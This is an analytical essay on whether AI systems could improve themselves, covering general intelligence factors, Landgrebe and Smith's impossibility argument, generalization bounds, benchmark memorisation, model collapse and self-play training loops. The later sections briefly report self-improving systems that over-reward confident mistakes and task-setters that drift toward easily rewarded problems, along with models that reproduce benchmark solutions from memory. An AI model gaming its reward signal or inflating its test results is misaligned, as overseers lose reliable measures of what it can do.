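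The idea of a single dimension of ability is harder to defend when the comparison includes people. Most people find abstract puzzles like Chollet's easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse has been true for many language models. No single score can explain both results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of pattern strange intelligence.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure generality, meaning average performance across a distribution of tasks, and stop assuming that a real property called intelligence causes it. To argue that generality doesn't require such a property, they imagine engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because no such quantity fits all three sports. The example assumes this failure, so it can't show that the search would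 fail for real tasks. But Dhar and colleagues are right that a system could be broadly capable without a single underlying ability, as Thomson's theory also implies.

### Shared data and shared scale

Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but they differ in how much text they train on and how much of it they can absorb. A model that absorbs more of a mixture of law, medicine and programming should improve at all three, which could help explain the general factor. Shared text alone couldn't explain it, because a cause that is the same for every model can't make some models better than others.

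Size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Size alone would then account for a little under a third of the differences between models in the general factor. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Size is only one part of scale, which also includes data and computing power. Krakauer's correction for release dates doesn't remove these effects, because companies release large and small models at the same time.

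Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

Suppose that law and medicine have nothing in common, and that one company spends $10 million on training data for each while another spends $1 million on each. The first company's models will be better at both, and a study of many such companies would find a general factor that reflected only differences in their budgets. If a company doubled its spending on law alone, its models' medical scores wouldn't change.

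Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which suggests that the correlation between benchmarks is at least partly contingent on what developers train for. This isn't conclusive, because training on those data might also help with other tasks. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it correlate with scores on the others. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

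If intelligence depends on particular tasks and data, AI could still become better than people at nearly everything, as long as somebody kept paying for the data and computing power. But a machine couldn't get there by improving a single general ability of its own.

### Alexander's reply to the charge of Platonism

Critics sometimes accuse people who expect an intelligence explosion of Platonism, the belief that abstract things such as intelligence exist apart from any particular examples. In response, the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that concepts are bundles of useful correlations, and that intelligence is no more mysterious than strength.

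Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other things. People say "stronger" because listing them all would take too long. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one could be the better boxer and the other could lift more. The word is still useful because different kinds of strength usually go together. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

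Alexander then argues that intelligence has been a useful idea in AI. For years, many experts expected progress to come from building in knowledge about language or vision. OpenAI did better with what he calls a giant "blob" of computing power and training data. The computer scientist Richard Sutton named this the Bitter Lesson. Alexander says that a bigger, better-arranged blob with more data improves at a very wide range of tasks, and that chimpanzees are smarter than cows for roughly the same reason.

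This is a good answer to the charge of Platonism. But since training data are one of the three ingredients, Alexander has given up the strong form of the independence premise and is defending the weak form. His correlations between people's test scores don't help much, because they don't show what would happen if one mind improved. His comparisons between small and large models are better evidence. Those models got better at many things together when developers increased their scale, though developers were also changing other things.

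Alexander uses an analogy to argue that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, without claiming that one will happen. In the analogy, a box of steroids has a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become even stronger. Humans did something similar when they became smart enough to invent writing, which let them pass on what amounted to training data.

The steroids would run out, and a stronger person would need another box. Three readers of Astral Codex Ten gave replies that are compatible with everything Alexander says about correlations. One said the argument establishes rising intelligence but not an explosion in the frightening sense. Another thought that if AI systems worked on improving themselves, their progress would be proportional to their intelligence, and therefore exponential for a while. The third had worked in drug development, where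 early discoveries came easily but later ones became so hard to find that progress almost stopped despite better techniques.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In arguments for an intelligence explosion, the word "intelligence" can change its meaning partway through. It first means skill at AI research, which a machine needs to design a better machine, and then success at nearly everything, including persuasion, strategy and running companies, which makes the conclusion alarming. If the word means skill at AI research throughout, a cycle of self-improvement is fairly plausible, but it produces only an excellent AI researcher. It is less clear that there is any one thing for the machine to increase if intelligence means success at everything.

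Chalmers's second version avoids the confusion by making the link between the two a separate premise. The general factor is some evidence for that premise, since models that are better at coding tend to be better at other things. But developers wanted those models to be good at many things, and a process that selected only for skill at AI research might weaken the correlation.

Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That is in the top 1%, so his chess skill clearly came with other abilities. But if chess skill and IQ were the same thing, the world's best player would have had one of the highest IQs in the world.

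A defender of the intelligence explosion could reasonably reply that a machine could improve several abilities at once. But it would need suitable data and tests for each, and progress on one might not speed up the others. A better reply is that a machine that excels at AI research could build other systems for the tasks it is bad at, just as people who could never beat Carlsen at chess have written programs that can. Its skill at AI research would then help with other tasks through the systems it builds, even if its own abilities were only weakly correlated.

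### Is general intelligence "compact"?

The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* discusses how much of general ability depends on a single method. If general intelligence is compact, there are efficient algorithms that work across real-world problems and aren't just collections of narrower algorithms. This is a version of the weak form, because the algorithms don't have to work in every conceivable world. The alternative is that general intelligence consists of many narrow problem-solvers plus some way of choosing, creating and combining them.

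The essay argues that this largely determines how fast AI could improve itself. If intelligence is compact, a better method of prediction in one field would help in many others, and gains could build on each other. If it is an ensemble, a machine would have to learn each field separately. The returns to better prediction within one field often shrink quickly, because once an insurer's forecasts are nearly right, making them slightly better earns little. Very superhuman intelligence might then be possible but not worth the cost. (The essay admits exceptions, such as markets where the best forecaster takes most of the profit.)

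Its evidence that people are ensembles comes mainly from vision. Damage to one region of the brain can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But the visual cortex of people born blind can take on other work, such as reading Braille, which is evidence against the ensemble view.

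The brain-damage cases show that adults have specialised machinery, but not that each piece had its own method of learning. We would expect a flexible learner to narrow as the babies did if it saw many human faces and hardly any monkey faces. A single learning method could produce a large collection of narrow skills, and the essay itself allows for an ensemble that creates new problem-solvers as it needs them.

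If the skills are created mostly by one shared procedure, a machine that improved that procedure would get better at learning many tasks at once. An ensemble could then also achieve much of the fast growth that the essay associates with compact intelligence, although each new skill would still need its own data.

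## Can a system handle situations that its training data do not represent?

A self-improving machine would repeatedly face design problems that its predecessors' data don't contain. How well it handles them depends on how they differ from the old ones. Learning theory can sometimes bound the resulting loss in performance. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that this loss always rules out general intelligence.

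### What the guarantees assume

Suppose that a law office holds back 10,000 marked messages that its spam filter never saw in training, and that the filter gets 2% of them wrong. A standard calculation then puts its true error rate at no more than 3.2%, with 95% probability. The margin of 1.2 percentage points depends only on the number of messages:

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.012

This works for any subject, but it assumes the held-back messages and all future messages are independent draws from the same task distribution. If a pharmacy installs the filter, the calculation no longer applies.

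Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*, how much of the guarantee survives a move like this. Leaving out the margin for sampling error, their bound is:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + difference + misfit

- **Difference:** Take any two rules that the learner could have adopted, and check how often they disagree about a message in each place. The difference is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules.
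- **Misfit:** Add a single rule's error rate in the old place to its error rate in the new one. The misfit is the lowest total that any available rule can achieve.

For example, one rule might treat drug names as a sign of spam while another ignores them. If the two rules disagree about 1% of the law office's mail and 41% of the pharmacy's, and no other pair has a larger gap, the difference is 40 points. Suppose the best single rule for both places gets 1% wrong at the law office and 2% wrong at the pharmacy, so the misfit is 1 + 2 = 3 points. A filter with a 2% error rate at the law office will then misclassify at most 2 + 40 + 3 = 45% of the pharmacy's mail.

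This is an upper limit, so a high figure doesn't mean the filter will fail. A filter that ignores drug names might get 2% wrong at the law office and only 3% wrong at the pharmacy, and its bound would also be 45%. The learner's inductive bias partly determines which kind of filter the law office gets.

Some changes don't increase the difference, such as a different font in the pharmacy's mail when none of the available rules look at fonts. The pharmacy can estimate the difference from unmarked mail, but it has to mark some messages to find the misfit. An offer of cheap antibiotics, for example, may be spam to a lawyer and useful to a pharmacist. If the two offices receive identical offers, no single rule can be right in both places.

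### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) used spam filtering as an example of a problem that suits machine learning. People repeatedly decide whether messages are spam, and both the messages and the decisions can be collected. They argued that nobody could collect enough examples of conversation, because it varies as much as human culture and behaviour as a whole, and that much of what people mean never appears in their words.

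Landgrebe and Smith wanted a machine that could discuss an open-ended range of topics without people having to make special efforts because they are talking to a machine. Today's chatbots come much closer to this than Siri and Alexa did in 2019, and they learned mostly from text that people had already written. This doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, who denied only that a machine could master dialogue "in its full generality". But chatbots have clearly made a great deal of progress despite the lack of representative data.

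Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give a more general argument, which the second edition of 2025 keeps. In outline, it runs:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
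4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" for systems like the weather and the stock market, whose elements and boundaries change, which take in energy from outside, and in which small differences can have large effects later. Having many parts is not enough to make a system complex in this sense. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

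They also apply this to self-improvement. A machine that could design a more intelligent successor would need people's help, at least at first, and would have to persuade them to help. Since they think only an AGI could persuade people to do this, they conclude that the cycle can't begin. That doesn't seem to follow, because an AI company that wants a better model doesn't need its current model to persuade it.

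### Does non-ergodicity prevent learning?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use ergodicity to explain why no sample can represent human behaviour. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%, with equal probability. The average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9, so in the long run almost every gambler loses about 5% a round, and the group's average is a poor predictor of any one gambler's result.

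Landgrebe and Smith argue that minds and societies are non-ergodic too. They conclude that the data a machine processes in use will always come from a different distribution than its training data, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. The odds in Peters's gamble never change, so a program could estimate them from a few hundred rounds and predict that most gamblers will lose nearly everything. Or suppose someone chooses at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The average over many runs is 50% heads, but each run settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Laplace's rule of succession would still give a good estimate of the chosen coin's bias within a few dozen tosses.

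Landgrebe and Smith accept that Peters's gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish that these patterns are missing. If they were missing from everything that people do, the weak form of the independence premise would be false, because a general learner would have too few shared regularities to use.

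A machine that can keep learning also doesn't need the distribution of its data to stay the same. Suppose spammers gradually change their methods, so that each week's mail differs from the previous week's by 1%, including any change in which messages count as spam. After a year, a filter that never retrains could be wrong about an extra 52% of messages. A filter that retrains every week on the latest mail would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy to the change, though it would have fewer examples to learn from. A sudden change is harder to handle because the filter will make mistakes before it has new data.

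### Fjelland, Rapaport and Simon

Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, endorses the argument against AGI. He repeats the book's example of how long to pause in a conversation, which depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. A computer would have to understand the whole situation to get this right. But he rejects the conclusion that machines will never rule the world. He thinks they could do serious harm without general intelligence, through their effects on the people who use them.

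Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show AGI to be impossible only in practice, and only with current mathematical techniques. To prove that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop, one assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith also call their result a mathematical impossibility, but instead of deriving a contradiction from the existence of an AGI, they examine the known kinds of model and argue that each falls short.

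They expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but they rule out the kind of revolution AGI would require, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also notes that the book's claim about language, that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material", applies only to statistical machine learning. An AI could also use other methods, such as explicit rules for common-sense reasoning.

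Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model when an imperfect one might be good enough. A self-driving car, for example, can be safer than human drivers without a proof that it will never crash. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they weren't asking for perfection. They think nobody can model how even a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, whether exactly or approximately.

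The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in a review on Philosophie.ch, distinguishes copying a particular system from making another system of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but a computer model can produce storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. An exact copy might matter to someone who hopes to live forever as software, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. The second premise in Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore sets a stricter requirement than an AGI has to meet.

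Simon also doubts that complexity separates brains from computers. A neural network's parameters change during training, and small differences can lead to different results, so training has some of the features that Landgrebe and Smith ascribe to complex systems. He admits that no one has yet shown that we can build a system with human-level intelligence.

### Would the argument also rule out human learning?

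People learn from unrepresentative data too. A child hears a tiny, local share of the world's conversations. Someone who learned to talk in the 1950s can still discuss smartphones with a teenager, although both the topic and the slang are new. If learning required a representative sample of every later situation, people couldn't do this.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. They also hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics. So on their own view, at least one physical system can handle these processes without representative data, so a lack of such data can't by itself rule out machines.

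Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to rely on the claim that nobody can model what the brain does. Some of their opponents argue that a computer could simulate any physical system, including a brain. They answer that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings, which nobody could measure in full. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the right model.

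That would be a good reason not to try simulating a brain particle by particle, but evolution produced brains without any mathematical model of them. Training a neural network can also produce abilities that nobody designed in detail. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as a mathematical model and think it has the same limits. Experiments can partly settle whether it does.

It also isn't clear how well people cope. Simon points out that computer models, despite their flaws, are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Either using such tools counts as coping, in which case a machine can cope with an imperfect model, or people can't cope either. Rapaport similarly argues that every model leaves things out, and that a mind that tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act.

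People have a head start over a machine that begins with no knowledge. Evolution has adapted them to their surroundings, and they can ask questions, try things and learn from their mistakes. A fair comparison would let the machine learn in these ways too. It would also count failures on both sides, because people who move to a country with different customs often spend months misunderstanding what happens around them.

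### A controlled test with strings of letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works on problems unlike those in training. Companies rarely disclose all their training data, so Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on data they had made themselves.

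The problems used two operations on short strings of letters. "Replace" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem named two operations to carry out in order, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer. For example, replacing and then rotating APPLE gives NCCYR and then CCYRN.

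| What the test required | Training example | Test example | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar combination | replace, replace | replace, replace | 100% |
| A new combination of familiar operations | replace, replace; replace, rotate; rotate, replace | rotate, rotate | 0.01% |
| One unfamiliar operation | replace, replace | replace, rotate | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | replace, replace | rotate, rotate | 0% |

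The last two rows are weak evidence about reasoning. If the training data contain only "replace", neither a model nor a person could work out from them what "rotate" means. The second row is much stronger evidence. The training data for those models included "rotate" as both a first and a second step, so a person could have worked out what to do when it appeared twice. The models usually produced the correct intermediate string but then gave the wrong answer, apparently because they followed the most similar combination from training.

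In another test, models trained only to replace and then rotate had to do the same operations in the opposite order. Their answers were always right, but their written steps were always wrong. The order does not affect the final string, so the models could reach the right answer by following the order they had learned.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. They lacked a general rule, but they usually adapted quickly when Zhao and colleagues gave them a little further training that included the unfamiliar combinations, even if these made up only 0.015% of the data.

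In the bound presented by Zhao and colleagues, the extra error depends on the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of cases. If the test contains only combinations that never appear in training, the distance is at its maximum of 1 and the bound holds even if the model gets everything wrong, so it can't explain why some new combinations are easier to learn than others. A tiny share of new examples also barely changes the distance, though it made a large difference to the models.

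Training did little to favour learning the operations separately, because memorising a recipe for each of the three combinations in the training data fits that data just as well. If there were 50 operations and the training data included 2,000 of the 2,500 possible pairs, learning the 50 operations would be much simpler than memorising 2,000 recipes. Models might then do better on the remaining pairs, but this experiment doesn't test that.

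Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also found them in two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, after training them further on the letter problems. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to very small models. However, they chose problems that the existing models had initially answered at random, so the results mainly show what those models learned from the additional training. They acknowledge that their artificial problems may not capture the richness of natural language.

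The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that such simple problems let a program check thousands of answers and find exactly where the reasoning went wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a model can write plausible steps without having learned the rule behind them. It doesn't show that models with much broader training must fail in the same way.

### How close are benchmarks to the training data?

Tests of commercial models are more realistic, but it is much harder to tell how new the questions are to the models. Landgrebe and Smith describe research in which some models could guess the incorrect options that testers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which would be difficult unless they had seen the questions before.

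SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in public software. The best models scored about 80%, but OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026. In an audit, OpenAI found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. It also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

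Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, when it came out, but its problems were also longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith therefore accept that memorisation explains only part of the drop, and that flawed benchmarks don't prove that AGI is impossible.

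They predict that machines will fail tests whose data are continually renewed and kept out of training, if developers can't optimise for the test. Their reason is that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols that were absent from their training. Taken literally, that reason is already false, since language models regularly answer questions in sentences that nobody has written before. The prediction is more interesting if it concerns new kinds of problem, but someone then has to define what makes a kind of problem new.

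### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, comes closer to testing this. It puts a system in small, game-like environments with no explanation of the rules or the goal, so the system has to discover them by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the environments.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to a model as it works.

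The standard result is the fairer one to compare with March's. It is strong evidence that current systems can work out unfamiliar rules from their own experience, at least in games like these. It also shows that it is risky to treat a low score as a permanent limit, because only six months earlier the March results had looked like excellent support for the claim that machines can't handle novelty.

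The score doesn't measure how far the games were from the training data. Even if a model has never seen the test games, its developers can study the published examples and train it on thousands of similar ones. The test games might then be new draws from a familiar distribution, which ordinary guarantees cover. A stronger test would use games by designers with very different ideas and compare results obtained before developers had time to prepare.

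The two September results came from the same model, so the harness accounts for the difference of about 37 percentage points. Better management of context might help with many long tasks, or it might suit this test in particular. The higher score measures the model and harness together, and it is weak evidence of how a system would perform in a market or a negotiation, where other people can change their behaviour in response.

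### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of open mathematical problems. An open problem is a good test of novelty in one respect, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. (Mathematicians would still have to search the literature, since someone may have solved the problem in a paper that few people have read.)

A new solution could still be close to the training data if it combined two published methods that nobody had thought to use together, though even that would be more than Zhao and colleagues' models managed with two operations on letters. Another solution might require an idea unlike anything in earlier work. Experts would have to compare the proof with existing work to tell which kind it was, and they might reasonably disagree about how original it was.

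Failure would be harder to interpret, because human mathematicians have failed to solve these problems too. The number of solutions would also mean little unless we knew how hard people had tried to solve each problem. A problem that three people have looked at may be unsolved only because nobody has spent a month on it.

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that mathematics has fixed rules, so solving an open problem wouldn't show that a machine can deal with a changing society. But designing a better learning program is more like solving an open problem than like dealing with society. Although nobody has written the program yet, the machine can test each attempt by running it.

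## Can an AI system supply its own data, tasks and checks?

A machine can test programs by running them, which suggests a way around the shortage of suitable data. If a system could write its own training examples, set its own problems and mark its own answers, it might keep improving after it had learned everything it could from people.

### What a closed loop can add

In a closed loop, a system learns only from its own output. Suppose a spam filter stops receiving mail and instead writes imitation messages, sorts them and retrains on the results. If spammers then started writing about parking fines, the filter could not detect the change however long it ran, because nothing it computes would depend on the new messages.

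A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

M is an unknown fact about the world, D is the system's data, B is its background knowledge, and Y is anything it works out from D and B. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The result can't reveal more about the world than the data and background knowledge did, however cleverly the system processes them.

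But a system usually hasn't worked out everything that its data imply. The number 8,051 determines its factors, but most people would need a while to find that they are 83 and 97. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) gives an example that amounts to searching a row of lockers for a coin. With 1,024 lockers, identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. Someone who opens half of them learns 5.5 bits on average, and someone who opens them all learns all 10, although the contents of the lockers never change. Computation can therefore let a system use information that it already had but couldn't use before.

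DeepMind's AlphaZero did this on a large scale. In 2017 it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and it beat the leading programs of the time. Its designers gave it the rules, which also determine who has won. The rules were therefore its verifier, and people had supplied them. Everything there is to know about good chess follows from the rules, so AlphaZero wasn't missing any information about the world. (It would have been if its task had been to beat one particular grandmaster by exploiting his bad habits.)

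AlphaZero is strong evidence that a system can do without human examples, but it provides no evidence that one can do without a verifier, because the rules determined whether each game was a win, a loss or a draw, regardless of what the program had predicted.

### Model collapse

Zenil points out that if a model is trained only to match the text its predecessor produces, the best it can do is copy that predecessor exactly. In practice it will do slightly worse. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a model's output, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A successor that learns only from that sample cannot recover the word.

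Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term "model collapse" for what happens when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output may bear little resemblance to the original data. They took a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's prediction of the next word was about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely words. They then trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one.

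The later models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points when their training data included none of the original articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. The loss was only minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, though the comparison isn't perfect because those models also trained for twice as long. Neither experiment used a verifier to check the quality of the generated text.

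Shumailov and colleagues also proved that a simple bell-shaped model eventually loses all its variety if each generation trains on a sample of fixed size and sees only its immediate predecessor's output. In a similar model, Zenil measures diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ, and shows that each generation loses, on average, 1/N of what remains, where N is the sample size. Half the diversity disappears in 69 generations with samples of 100, but in about 693,000 with samples of a million. Sampling errors alone would therefore ruin a model slowly when samples are large, but real networks also make errors that larger samples don't remove.

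In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They repeated the experiment with small language models and children's stories, either replacing the old stories with new ones in each generation or adding the new ones to the old. Replacing the stories made the models steadily worse, while keeping them all left the error the same or slightly lower.

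They also worked out what happens when each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data from earlier generations. Taking the first model's error as 1, their formulas give:

| Generation | New data replace old | New data replace old, but the dataset grows | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The *i*th dataset makes up only 1/*i* of the total when it arrives, so each new dataset's errors count for less than the previous one's.

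This shows that collapse is avoidable, but the system's error still rose to 1.64 times its original level before it levelled off, so the system was hardly improving itself. Keeping the data did not always work so well. Models that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment. The stories protected the models because they came from outside the loop, even though no person had written them.

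### How little outside data is enough?

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a learner that receives a mixture of real and generated data in every round, can't tell which is which, and keeps it all. Its only task is to estimate the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. Each round's fresh real data makes up some share of all the data collected so far. If the sum of these shares grows without limit over the rounds, the learner eventually gets both estimates right.

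If the batches are equal in size, 1% real data in each is enough. The share can even fall towards zero, provided it falls very slowly. It falls too fast if the tenth batch is one-tenth real, the hundredth is one-hundredth real, and so on.

A small share of real data can guarantee eventual success but still be nearly useless in practice, because success may take a very long time. With only real data, twice as much data halves the squared error of the estimated average. If 90% of each batch is generated, their model implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about a million billion times as much.

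An earlier version of Zenil's paper claimed to prove that collapse is inevitable if the share of outside data tends to zero. The revised version contains a counterexample. In an idealised model without sampling errors, outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on remove the system's initial error completely, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on permanently leave half of it. Both sequences tend to zero, so the outcome depends on the total correction the system receives.

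Repeated copying can also be useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that when generations of very simple networks learn from each other's output, the data can settle into a regular structure instead of degrading. This makes sense if copying gradually replaces the details of the data with the learner's inductive bias. That is an improvement only if the bias suits the world, which the loop can't check by itself.

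### Setting its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that sets itself programming problems and then tries to solve them. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and adds three. It can turn this into three kinds of problem:

- predict the output for an input of 5
- find an input that gives 13
- work out the program from examples, such as 1 giving 5 and 4 giving 11

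The system runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. It then uses the results to mark the answers. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver solves only occasionally, so the problems should become harder as the solver improves.

The verifier here is the software that runs the code, and programmers wrote that software for other purposes. It lets the model generate problems without already having the answers, because a program's author may not be able to predict its output. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the system starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of human text.

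In a successor called R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems for another, again without any human tasks. R-Zero takes the solver's most common answer as correct, so this system does supply its own verifier. That works as long as the solver's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. But if the solver misunderstands something about probability and makes the same mistake in seven attempts out of ten, training will reward the mistake. Agent0, another successor, uses self-set tasks to train a tool-using model.

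*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes several ways self-play goes wrong. Systems that reward confident answers tend to over-reward confident mistakes. Task-setters drift towards a narrow range of problems that earn them a reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. One study in the survey concludes that self-play normally collapses unless developers control both which examples enter the training data and what ties the reward to reality.

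Programming problems are useful because a computer can check many of them with little computation. A model could also generate a million contract law problems for itself, but a computer can't run a contract to find out whether a judge would enforce it.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct ones. The program usually relies on an answer key or a set of software tests, which people supply along with the problems. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to do anything it couldn't already do.

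In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and often solved more when given hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't give them new ways to reason.

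A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 1% to 60%, users will see a large improvement, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts will rise only from 92% to nearly 100%.

In *ProRL*, published the same year, Nvidia researchers reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems, and reported that it could then solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

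These results don't necessarily conflict, because short training might improve existing abilities and longer training might add new ones. It is also hard to tell whether an ability is new. If a question has 1,000 possible answers, 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. With unlimited attempts, a program that typed at random would eventually solve every problem, but nobody would say it could do mathematics.

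AlphaZero is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. It started with random moves. If three of the 30 legal moves at each turn were good, the chance of making 40 good moves in a row at random would be one in 10^40. AlphaZero learned in stages, because even a game between two terrible players has a winner and so provides a reward. A very hard mathematical problem may not allow this. If a model's chance of solving it is one in a million, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly earn no reward, and the model will learn nothing from them. This is one reason to have a system set itself problems of the right difficulty.

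Correct rewards don't make training stable either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learning to write code improved and then got worse, with performance sometimes falling almost to zero, even though the tests used to grade their code were sound.

Whether training creates "new" abilities may not matter much for the argument about self-improvement. A laboratory that gets a correct program on the first attempt instead of the hundredth can do more research with the same computers. But if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the gains will end once the model consistently produces the best work it was already capable of.

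### What replaces human judgement?

Chen and colleagues argue that every self-improvement loop depends on the claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". They rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal, because these accept only valid proofs. Tests that run a program, which can miss errors, rank second, models trained to judge other models' work rank third, and a model's own confidence ranks last. In the papers they surveyed, the systems that improved most tended to have more reliable signals, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

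In one experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly ended up rephrasing what they had already written. They started making progress again after a single outside check at the third round. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that revising text by self-criticism usually stops helping within a few rounds.

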